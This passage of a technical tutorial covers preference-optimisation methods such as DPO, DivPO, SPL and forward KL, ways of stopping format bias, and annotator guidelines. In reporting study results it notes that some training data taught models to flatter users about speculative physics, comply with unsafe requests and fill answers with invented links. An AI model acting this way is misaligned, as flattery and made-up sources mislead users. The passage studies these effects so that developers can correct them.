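Training with DDPO made the model's answers more varied, but the model followed instructions much less reliably and complied with harmful requests about seven times as often as before. The loss may not have caused all of these problems, because DDPO used stories by Reddit users, while REDIPO used filtered responses in the model's own style to the same prompts. A fair test of the weighting would use the same responses for both.

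Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four qualities:

$$\lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\kappa$$

Here $\delta$ is diversity, $\nu$ is novelty (how much the spread of meanings among a response's words differs from that in other responses), $\xi$ is surprise (how improbable another language model finds the text) and $\kappa$ is a reward model's quality score. The developer sets the four $\lambda$ values. They trained on about 42,000 pairs drawn from psychological tests of creativity, with answers given by some people and rated by others.

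Each added term improved the property it measured, but this result is partly circular because training and testing used the same formulas for diversity, novelty and surprise. On NoveltyBench, a more independent check, the models also scored higher on novelty than the comparison models, though the version trained only with SFT had higher quality. In most cases, adding the quality term improved quality and reduced the gain on the other measures. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed more unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. Some of their data comes from tests of malevolent creativity, so again the cause could be the data, the weights or both.

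Some reinforcement learning methods also reward diversity. A baseline in *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity score, so a response needs both to earn a high reward. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* scores a group of responses together using the determinant of their similarity matrix, which is zero if two responses are identical. These methods need fresh samples throughout training, while DivPO, REDIPO and DDPO can work from a fixed dataset.

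### Do these methods vary the format?

Most of the evidence above concerns content, but format can behave differently. Suppose that notes A, B and C in the invented pool all have a heading and bullets, while D, E and F are plain paragraphs. The usual rule chooses A over F, and DivPO chooses C over E. Both pairs favor a bulleted note over a plain one, so DivPO can add variety in content while widening the format gap. REDIPO chooses C over A, which are both bulleted, so its pair adds nothing to the gap. But none of the rules makes D, the best plain note, a chosen response.

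REDIPO's rewriting step makes this outcome more likely. The instruct model rewrites each answer in its own style while keeping the content, so if it puts headings on everything, the recovered answers may get headings too. The reward filter could also remove plain responses if the reward model scores formatted ones higher. Embeddings do little to correct this because they largely fail to capture layout.

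On the monster prompt, for example, all ten of the instruct model's answers began with the label "Monster Name:". The base model used that label in three of its ten answers and began the others in several different ways. After REDIPO, all ten answers began with either "Name:" or "Monster Name:". The content had changed more, with creatures such as a stone spider and a void that absorbs light, but seven of the ten names still contained "Glimmer" or "Gloom", and three of the backstories had a child called Elara. REDIPO's answers from Llama to a prompt asking for a combat sport ranged from one word to several sentences, so the method does not always preserve the form exactly.

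Chung and colleagues measured style separately from meaning for both DDPO and DivPO. One version of DDPO calculates deviation with an embedding model trained to recognise whether two texts share an author, and it increased diversity on that measure. Their DivPO runs, which used both meaning and style to pick pairs, raised style diversity only slightly above DPO's level. These results are weak evidence about headings and lists, because the training data consisted of stories, which are nearly all prose, and the human evaluators saw only summaries. Creative preference optimisation measures meaning and word choice but not layout.

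A developer could replace the embeddings with format tags. DivPO would then choose the good response with the rarest format, and DDPO would give rare formats more weight. In the earlier example, where lists appear in 60% of chosen and 50% of rejected responses, weighting pairs with a chosen prose response 1.5 times as much as pairs with a chosen list would cancel the difference. None of these papers tested this.

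Rewarding rare layouts adds variety among responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't make the format follow the request. The developer should therefore limit the good group to responses whose format suits the prompt before looking for a rare one, then repeat the audit on the selected pairs.

For the condolence request, that limit would leave D as the only good candidate, with a reward of 0.60 against 0.90 for A. If A's bullets raised its reward, D may be much closer to A in quality than in reward. The scoring has to stop favoring bullets, because a better selection rule can't correct that error, and neither can human annotators if they never see a plain note.

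## Keeping format from deciding the preference

If a judge prefers a condolence note because of its bullets, the developer can repair the pair before training or change the loss so that bullets count for less. In the previous section's pool, note A has a heading and bullets, and note D is in plain paragraphs. Suppose A also recalls the stories that the colleague's father used to tell, while D offers only general sympathy. The judge chose A, but the label doesn't show whether the stories or the bullets decided the choice.

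### Repairing the pair

The simplest fix is to give both notes the same layout. A language model rewrites A and D as plain paragraphs, keeping each note's content, and the judge compares them again. D needs rewriting even though it is already plain, because otherwise the rewriting model's phrasing would appear only in A and become a new cue. If A still wins, the pair teaches the model being trained to mention the father's stories, with no difference in format. If D wins, A probably won the first comparison because of its bullets.

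If both responses in a pair have the same layout, the model can't learn from that pair which layout is better. For example, if the SFT model already puts bullets in condolence notes, training it on pairs of plain notes does little to change that. Matching the layouts also makes the two responses more similar, which may increase likelihood displacement, and the model that rewrites them may drop or invent details.

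Another repair keeps both layouts and adds a mirrored pair, in which A's content is in plain paragraphs and D's is in bullets. Let $c$ be the score that A's content gains over D's, and $f$ the score that the model gives to bullets. A leads by $c + f$ in the original pair and by $c - f$ in the mirrored one, so the loss over both is

$$-\log\sigma(c+f) - \log\sigma(c-f)$$

For any value of $c$, this is lowest at $f = 0$. Training on both pairs therefore rewards the content without favouring bullets. The judge has to label the mirrored pair separately, because A's content may lose once it has no bullets.

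Reweighting existing pairs is cheaper. In the audit example, lists made up 67% of the chosen and 27% of the rejected responses among 300 pairs of personal messages. If the format of the chosen response is independent of the format of the rejected one, a list beat another format in about 147 pairs and lost in about 27. Giving each of the 27 pairs a weight of 5.5 balances the two groups, but any odd feature of those pairs then counts 5.5 times as much. Deleting 120 of the 147 pairs would also balance the groups, but it would reduce accuracy much as filtering did in the 2024 experiments.

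Balancing formats across preferred and rejected responses makes the data neutral about layout, which is wrong for recipes if lists suit them better. The developer should therefore balance each type of request separately and, where one format is better, leave it more common among the preferred responses.

A third repair is to state the wanted format in the prompt. The developer makes two preference pairs from the bulleted and plain versions of A, which have the same content. The developer marks the bulleted version as chosen when the request includes "use a heading and bullets", and the plain version as chosen when it includes "write in plain paragraphs". The model can fit both pairs only by making its layout depend on the instruction.

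This leaves out users who don't mention layout, such as the one who asks when the Suez Canal opened. For them, the developer can add matched pairs without any instruction, in which the preferred response has the layout that suits the request, such as plain paragraphs for the condolence note and a list for the soup. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a few hundred matched pairs were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for lists. A similar number might teach a model when to use lists, but that experiment trained in a single preference for all requests and did not test one that depends on the request.

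### Subtracting a known cue from the loss

A developer can also leave the pairs alone and correct the loss. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, did this for length. They subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The ideal model then satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda|y|}{\beta}\right)$$

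Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta g(y) + \lambda|y|$ plus a constant, where $g$ is the gain as before. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives the new loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)] + \lambda\,[\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,]\big)\Big]$$

When the chosen response is longer, the added term is positive, so the loss gives the pair less weight, as if the model had already partly learned it. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 50, the added term is 1.5, and the initial weight of the update falls from 0.50 to 0.18. If the shorter response had been chosen, the weight would have risen to 0.82.

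Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small model, on conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalty, lengths stayed close to the SFT model's. The penalty slightly raised GPT-4's preference for the answers on conversations and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

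The penalty also worked better than raising $\beta$. Ordinary DPO produced shorter answers at $\beta = 0.5$ than at lower values. Penalised runs with a lower $\beta$ matched that length, with win rates almost 20% higher on conversations and almost 15% higher on summaries. A high $\beta$ restrains every change from the reference model, including improvements, whereas the penalty restrains only length.

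Park and colleagues found that DPO's implied reward, $\beta g(y)$, hardly depended on length for responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation for responses the trained model wrote. An audit of the training pairs alone would have missed most of this bias. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes the likelihood instead of adding a penalty, and reports better performance with answers 10 to 40% shorter.

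The same derivation works for any feature that a program can score. Replace $|y|$ with $s(y)$, which is 1 for a list and 0 for prose, and return to the earlier example in which lists make up 60% of chosen and 50% of rejected responses. At the optimum, the penalty divides the odds of a list by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes lists half the time, the results are:

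| $\lambda$ | Share of lists at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.405 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 28% |

Setting $\lambda = \log 1.5$ cancels the bias exactly. This value is the logarithm of list wins divided by list losses among the mixed pairs, so the audit provides a first estimate. But the small $\beta$ magnifies errors in $\lambda$ as well as preferences, so it is safer to try several values and measure the outputs. The estimate also removes any advantage lists gained from better content. A penalty applied only to personal messages would not affect recipes, but Park and colleagues used the same penalty for every prompt.

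### Finding cues that nobody listed

A penalty only works on a cue that someone has identified. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for unidentified cues in Dolci, the open data used to train the OLMo 3 Instruct models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a language model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

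Their autoencoder had about 65,000 features, too many to inspect one by one, so they grouped those that tend to occur together into 814 clusters. For each pair and each cluster $m$, they computed

$$u_m = \frac{(\text{features present only in the chosen response}) - (\text{features present only in the rejected one})}{\text{features in the cluster}}$$

A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of the response's tokens. The average of $u_m$ over pairs is analogous to a format gap, but for concepts instead of layout tags.

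Next they sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response, regardless of which response won. Grouping by the winners would have made the test circular, because the groups would necessarily differ in what won. For each group, they compared the average $u_m$ inside and outside it, and kept differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data. A language model then wrote a description of each group for a person to check.

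Comparing inside with outside removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as longer chosen responses. It would also remove a preference for bold text that was equally strong everywhere, which is the pattern that leads to format collapse. Formatting did appear in Bhalla and colleagues' results, but a developer using this method should also look at the plain averages.

A companion analysis selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express a concept and tests which concepts in the responses win more in those pairs than in others. Applied to layout, it could show separately whether lists win for recipes and whether they win for condolence notes, without a predefined list of request types.

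To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The analysis by response concept explained 90% of the variation in how much each cluster changed, and the analysis by prompt explained 58%. The lower figure is unsurprising because many prompt groups hold only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures may be lower on other requests.

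The search found patterns that a count of headings would miss. Some pairs trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, and DPO did weaken its refusals. Others trained it to flatter users who asked about speculative physics, or to fill answers on sensitive subjects with links that were nearly all invented.

### Planting a trait and taking it out again

Once a developer has found a concept, they need a way to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues tested four methods on traits they had planted, including formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. For 5% of the preference prompts (about 13,700), they replaced the chosen response with one that had the trait and the rejected response with a neutral one. They also rewrote 5% of the SFT responses, because it is hard to use DPO to teach a trait that the starting model almost never produces. After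 training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in half of its sampled answers on OLMES, a set of tests mostly about reasoning and problem-solving.

Inoculation prompting and activation steering both make the trait likely during training, which sounds backwards. If something temporary already accounts for the trait, the model has less need to change its permanent behaviour to fit the pairs. The four methods are:

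- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to show the trait to the prompt of the chosen response. The developer drops the instruction after training.
- **Activation steering** shifts the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, then stops. The direction of the shift is the average activity on responses with the trait minus the average on neutral ones.
- **Token filtering** leaves out of the loss the words that a classifier associates with the trait.
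- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the trait. In DPO it has the same form as the length penalty, with the trait score in place of length.

The format instruction described earlier is meant to teach the model to obey requests about layout. Inoculation is similar, but it is meant to leave the default behaviour unchanged once the instruction is gone.

All four methods made the planted traits less common. Token filtering was the least reliable on broad traits such as formality, which are spread over a whole response and can't be removed by cutting a few words. The goblin trait was easier to remove because it consists of particular words. The test conditions were favourable, since the researchers knew exactly what they had planted and had clean examples to build a detector from.

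### Bold text, tables and em dashes

Dolci's own formatting was a harder test. After DPO on the unmodified data, Llama-3.1-8B used more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. In each run, Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these features, then counted all five by searching the text of the model's answers. They report the results as recovery. A feature has 0% recovery if it stays at its rate after ordinary DPO and 100% if it returns to its rate after SFT. For example, if bold text appeared in 20% of answers after SFT, 60% after DPO and 30% after a corrected run, recovery would be 75%.

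Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, generally with little loss of accuracy on OLMES. Filtering suits this task because bold text and tables depend on a few specific characters. The detector also mattered a lot. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, worked well for filtering but poorly for reward shaping.

Nearly every method also reduced features that it did not target. A probe trained to find bold text reacted to heavy formatting in general, so removing what it flagged also reduced emoji and tables. This helps a developer who wants plainer answers overall but hurts one who wants to remove bold text and keep tables. Detectors built from autoencoder features were more selective but weaker. The autoencoder may have separate features for bold text in Markdown and in LaTeX, and a detector that uses only some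 of them misses the bold text that the others represent.

Recovery doesn't measure whether the format suits the request. A model that stopped using tables, even where one would help, could score 100%. Recovery is also measured against the SFT model's rate, which is a poor target if SFT caused the problem.

The same four methods had mixed success on the other habits. In safety tests on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues dropped inoculation prompting from that test because it gave no consistent improvement. Steering on the chosen responses weakened the direction it relied on, apparently because the model learned to counteract it. Steering on the rejected responses worked better.

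Of the four habits tied to particular prompts, even the best method statistically significantly reduced only invented links. General flattery was already common after SFT, and DPO barely changed it. Increasing the penalty brought it back to about the SFT level, and larger penalties lowered accuracy without reducing flattery further. A penalty during DPO therefore does little to reduce a habit that the model learned during SFT.

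### Giving entropy its own weight

The methods so far need a named cue. An alternative is to change the objective so that it magnifies every preference less, whatever the cause. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

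The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures variety as it did for formats, but over whole responses and with natural logarithms. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is high when the model writes things that the reference model finds unlikely. In RLHF and DPO, $\beta$ is the weight on both. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, and maximises

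$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the best model, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$, with a constant $\mu$ to keep the probabilities adding up to one:

$$r(x,y) - \alpha\log\pi(y) - \alpha + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \mu = 0$$

It follows that

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

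Solving for the reward and using the Bradley-Terry model, as in DPO, gives a loss that needs no reinforcement learning:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With $\alpha = \beta$ this is DPO. Separate weights matter most when the reference model already has a strong habit. Suppose it writes 90% of condolence notes as lists, and that judges prefer prose 60% of the time:

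| Objective | Share of lists at the optimum |
|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 14% |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 86% |
| SPL, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 45% |

DPO with a small $\beta$ turns a mild preference for prose into a strong one, while a large $\beta$ avoids that but keeps most of the model's earlier formatting. SPL comes close to the 40% that the judges' preferences imply.

SPL's optimal policy is DPO's optimal policy at the same $\beta$, raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and renormalized. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ therefore acts as a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution over each token, so a long answer gives the model many chances to pick a bad token. SPL instead flattens the probabilities of complete responses and keeps their order.

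Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human preferences with $\beta = 0.1$ and response-level temperatures from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings, and beat every sampling method they tried, including top-p, in six. SPL's quality fell as $\alpha$ increased, but its text never became mostly nonsense, whereas DPO's did soon after the token temperature passed 1.5.

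Extra variety also helped on the hardest school mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem, SPL solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Slocum and colleagues recommend a setting between DPO and full proportionality. Some disagreement among judges is error, and favouring the majority helps to correct it.

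SPL keeps DPO's ranking of responses, which is also a limitation when the problem is format collapse. If biased pairs lead DPO to rank a bulleted condolence note first, SPL ranks it first too. The model may use bullets 60% of the time instead of 98%, which makes its responses to that prompt more varied but doesn't make the layout suit the request.

### Forward KL and entropy under constraints

The direction of the KL penalty also affects how much variety remains. The usual, reverse form averages over what the trained model writes, so abandoning a format is cheap. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over what the reference model writes, and it grows without limit as the trained model stops producing something that the reference model does. The optimum becomes

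$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\mu - r(y)}$$

where $\mu$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. Start from an even split between lists and prose, with $\beta = 0.1$. If 60% of judges prefer lists, forward KL gives 89% lists, compared with 98% for reverse KL. If 80% prefer lists, prose keeps 3.5% of the probability, compared with about one in a million.

In practice the method has little room for adjustment. Slocum and colleagues trained models with seven penalties that ranged from reverse to forward KL. They stopped at forward KL because anything beyond it produced incoherent text. Forward KL also preserves whatever the reference model does, including undesirable behavior learned in SFT.

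*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reverses the usual set-up with QEMPO, a method that maximises entropy subject to a requirement on quality. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model. If quality is measured as average reward, the standard solution to the QEMPO-KL problem has the same form as SPL's, with weights that follow from the limits the developer sets. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, QEMPO's entropy is at least as high as QEMPO-KL's, which is at least as high as RLHF's. It also reports more varied wording, meaning and grammar on several models, with no loss of quality.

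A quality requirement can protect the bias the developer wants to remove. Suppose lists and prose are the only options and the reward model scores lists higher. Any increase in prose then lowers the average reward, so a model that must match RLHF's reward must also keep RLHF's 98% share of lists. Entropy could still increase through different wording within the lists. The scores that set the requirement should therefore come from a judge that has passed the matched-pair test, or be computed on text with the Markdown removed.

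### Choosing between them

| Method | Known cue? | New labels? | Extra computing | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layout or mirrored pairs | Yes | Yes | Rewriting each pair | Possible errors in rewriting |
| Format penalty or reward shaping | Yes | No | Little with a parser, more with a learned detector | Small for length and style, larger for strong penalties |
| Token filtering | Yes | No | A detector run over the data | Small for style |
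| Higher $\beta$ in DPO | No | No | None | Win rates 15 to 20% lower than a length penalty at equal length |
| SPL | No | No | Several runs to choose $\alpha$ | Grows with $\alpha/\beta$ |
| Forward KL | No | No | Several runs to choose the penalty | Incoherent text just beyond it |

These trade-offs were measured on different models and tests, so they are only a rough guide. When the audit has identified a cue, a penalty is the easiest correction to try because it keeps every pair and its label. Matched pairs take more work, but they are the only option here that directly teaches the model which layout suits which request. SPL is more useful when several layouts are acceptable and the model overuses one of them.

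None of the experiments used SimPO. A penalty can be added to its loss as in DPO, though Park and colleagues warn that other losses may respond differently. Setting the reference model's weight in SPL to zero gives SimPO's loss without the target margin or the division by length. SimPO's $\beta$ therefore corresponds to SPL's entropy weight, and raising it reduces the difference in log-probability needed to fit a 60 to 40 preference. This follows from the algebra, but a developer would still have to test whether raising $\beta$ produces more varied layouts in practice.

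## Writing annotator guidelines: consistency against variety

A developer who commissions new preference labels can influence them through the guidelines that tell annotators what counts as a better response. Guidelines usually aim for consistency, and a rule about format is an easy way to get it because annotators can easily see, for example, which of two condolence notes has bullets. But the same rule can make the chosen responses uniform.

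### The case for strict guidelines

Strict guidelines make annotators agree more often. Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label, but some matches are luck. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

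Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, measured how much guidelines matter for hate speech. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
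| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference, apparently because annotators with little guidance fell back on their own views. Agreement was 74%, but kappa was only 0.20. These figures imply that about 80% of the labels fell in one category, so chance alone would produce about 67% agreement.

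Better guidelines can also reduce wrong labels. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a vote of five 84%. If better guidelines raised a single annotator's accuracy to 90%, that annotator would be more accurate than a vote of five, at a fifth of the labelling cost.

Clear rules on how strong a verdict should be also make batches from different teams easier to compare. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe 40,476 pairs labelled through two companies. Annotators from one company mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from the other more often gave hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though the second company's prompts may also have been easier. Without clear rules, a developer can't tell which explanation is right.

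Strict guidelines also make the product more predictable. A social media company needs a model that applies its content policy, whatever the annotators think of it. Similarly, a company with a house style for support replies needs a model that follows that style.

### How a format rule raises agreement

Suppose that two annotators label 1,000 pairs and a third settles their disagreements. In 700 pairs, one response is a list and the other is prose. Another 150 pairs have two lists, and 150 have two prose responses. The developer finds the agreement disappointing, adds the rule "prefer structured answers" and has the same pairs labelled again. These are the invented results:

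| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 700 mixed pairs | 500 (71%) | 700 (100%) |
| Agreement on the 300 same-format pairs | 180 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Agreement on all pairs | 68% | 88% |
| Kappa, with 50% chance agreement | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Lists among chosen responses | 55% | 85% |
| Lists among rejected responses | 45% | 15% |

Kappa has more than doubled, but the annotators are no better at judging content. On the pairs where they can't use format to decide, they still agree only 60% of the time (a kappa of 0.20). The whole improvement comes from the mixed pairs, which an annotator can now label without reading either response.

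Kappa measures whether annotators give the same label, and they can all give the same wrong one. Before the rule, prose won 300 of the mixed pairs, and the rule flipped all 300 of those labels. If prose was better in most of those pairs, the labels got worse as kappa rose. The format gap for lists also grew from 10 points to 70, and DPO can amplify even a 10-point gap.

A strict rule can require different formats for different requests. Suppose the guidelines require lists in recipes and plain paragraphs in personal messages, and half of the mixed pairs come from each type of request. Annotators could agree just as often, with the same kappa of 0.76. Lists would make up 50% of the chosen responses (150 from the pairs with two lists and 350 from the mixed pairs), and the chosen format would depend on the request. But such a rule covers only the requests its author thought of, and it allows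 only one layout for each.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Röttger and colleagues call guidelines prescriptive if annotators are meant to apply one stated view, and descriptive if annotators are meant to give their own. They don't consider either approach better in general. They advise choosing one deliberately, because data collected without that choice neither reflects one view consistently nor gives an interpretable record of many.

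The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines determines how to interpret a low kappa. Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer should fix whichever is at fault. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, so kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the data or of the annotators' work.

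Each approach has drawbacks. Someone has to decide which view prescriptive guidelines will enforce, and may overlook minority views. No set of rules covers every case, so annotators still have to use some personal judgement. Descriptive labelling needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population's opinions, which few dataset creators can afford.

A preference label usually combines questions of fact with questions of taste. Annotators who disagree about when the Suez Canal opened need a better source or clearer instructions, because there is one correct answer. But sensible people can disagree about whether a condolence note should be a formal letter or a few plain sentences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes disagreement as noise, which a better method can remove, from disagreement as signal, which is worth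 recording and analysing. The same guidelines can therefore be prescriptive about facts and descriptive about layout, provided annotators answer the two questions separately.

### Three published approaches

Early guidelines focused on broad qualities. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT asked annotators to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Anthropic gave the annotators of its helpfulness data, published the same year, much lighter instructions and largely let them interpret "helpful" for themselves. Anthropic's approach was close to descriptive, but a descriptive dataset needs several opinions on each item. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public datasets from this period have either a single annotator or one consensus label per item, which hides any disagreement.

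HelpSteer3-Preference has much more detailed guidelines. Annotators rate each response on five scales and then compare the two. The guidelines tell them which considerations come first: overall helpfulness, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language. Format comes in at several points:

- If the user asked for a particular format, a response without it has failed to follow instructions, which is more serious than a clarity problem.
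- Otherwise, annotators should generally prefer responses that are more readable because of their formatting, such as appropriate paragraphs, lists and tables.
- A major difference in readability and formatting is enough for the strongest verdict, "much better".
- There is no label for a tie. Annotators who consider two responses equal should slightly prefer the shorter one.

The first of these fits the format to the request. In the second, the word "appropriate" allows a plain condolence note, but the guidelines give no example of a request better answered without lists or tables. A hurried annotator could easily read the second as "prefer structured answers".

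The tie rule is also a format rule. It counteracts the common bias towards long answers, but when an annotator sees no difference in quality, the label reflects only length. Wang and colleagues later remove some near-ties by averaging the annotators' verdicts and excluding pairs that come out even from reward model training. But if all the annotators follow the tie rule, their verdicts agree and the pair stays in.

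The dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.890, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to careful recruitment and partly to filtering. Three to five people labelled each pair. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Such filtering raises kappa whatever the quality of the labels. If five annotators flip coins to choose between two responses, at least three must match, so keeping the three most similar labels produces perfect agreement by chance. The effect is weaker with fewer annotators and a six-point scale, but filtering still raises kappa.

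HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, gives some idea of the difference. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.878 for its filtered preference labels, while *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.389 for all the dataset's annotations. Filtering can't explain the whole gap, because the second figure is based on preferences derived from separate helpfulness scores. A developer should still report kappa before any filtering.

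### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. Annotators favoured different responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight. These are the most relevant causes, and one pair can have several:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
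|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asked how two styles of Chinese hot pot differ. One response was a numbered list of differences and the other had a heading for each style. Neither layout is wrong, and a rule requiring one of them would raise agreement among annotators without giving the developer any information about quality.

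The percentages are rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories from 100 disagreements per dataset, then three of them independently classified 50 more from each. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so classifying the causes of disagreement is also partly a matter of judgement. But detail and format were clearly common causes, and errors caused only a minority of cases. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that training and clearer guidelines can reduce annotators' mistakes, but that disagreement from real ambiguity or taste should stay in the data.

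Ordinary reward models lose this information. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label. A language model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs and in 73.1% of its high-agreement pairs. If contested pairs are often about format, such a judge will often prefer one layout where annotators were divided.

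### A bias that annotators share

Even when annotators agree, they may have the same bias, and no vote among them will remove it. Typicality bias is the tendency of judges to prefer familiar-sounding text when quality is equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, base the idea on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe text that is easy to process. They model the reward that annotators' choices imply as

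$$r = u(x,y) + \alpha\,\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

Here $u$ is how useful the response really is. The response's probability under a base model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is a proxy for familiarity, because a base model gives ordinary text a high probability. The constant $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, the first dataset in the series, in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used a regression to test whether the more probable response also had the higher helpfulness rating. It usually did, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. Responses that are equally correct can still differ in clarity or tone,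 so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

If a developer then optimises this reward with RLHF, with the base model as the reference model, the best model satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,u(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If one of two equally good condolence notes is 1.5 times as probable as the other under the base model, tuning with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ makes it $1.5^2$, or 2.25, times as probable. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.4 makes it $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, times as probable. The measured value of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole response.

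The regression measured how predictable the text was, so any conclusion about layout is an inference. People are probably used to seeing condolence notes in plain paragraphs and recipes as lists, so typicality bias could favour suitable formats. It would still work against a suitable but unusual format, such as a recipe told as a story.

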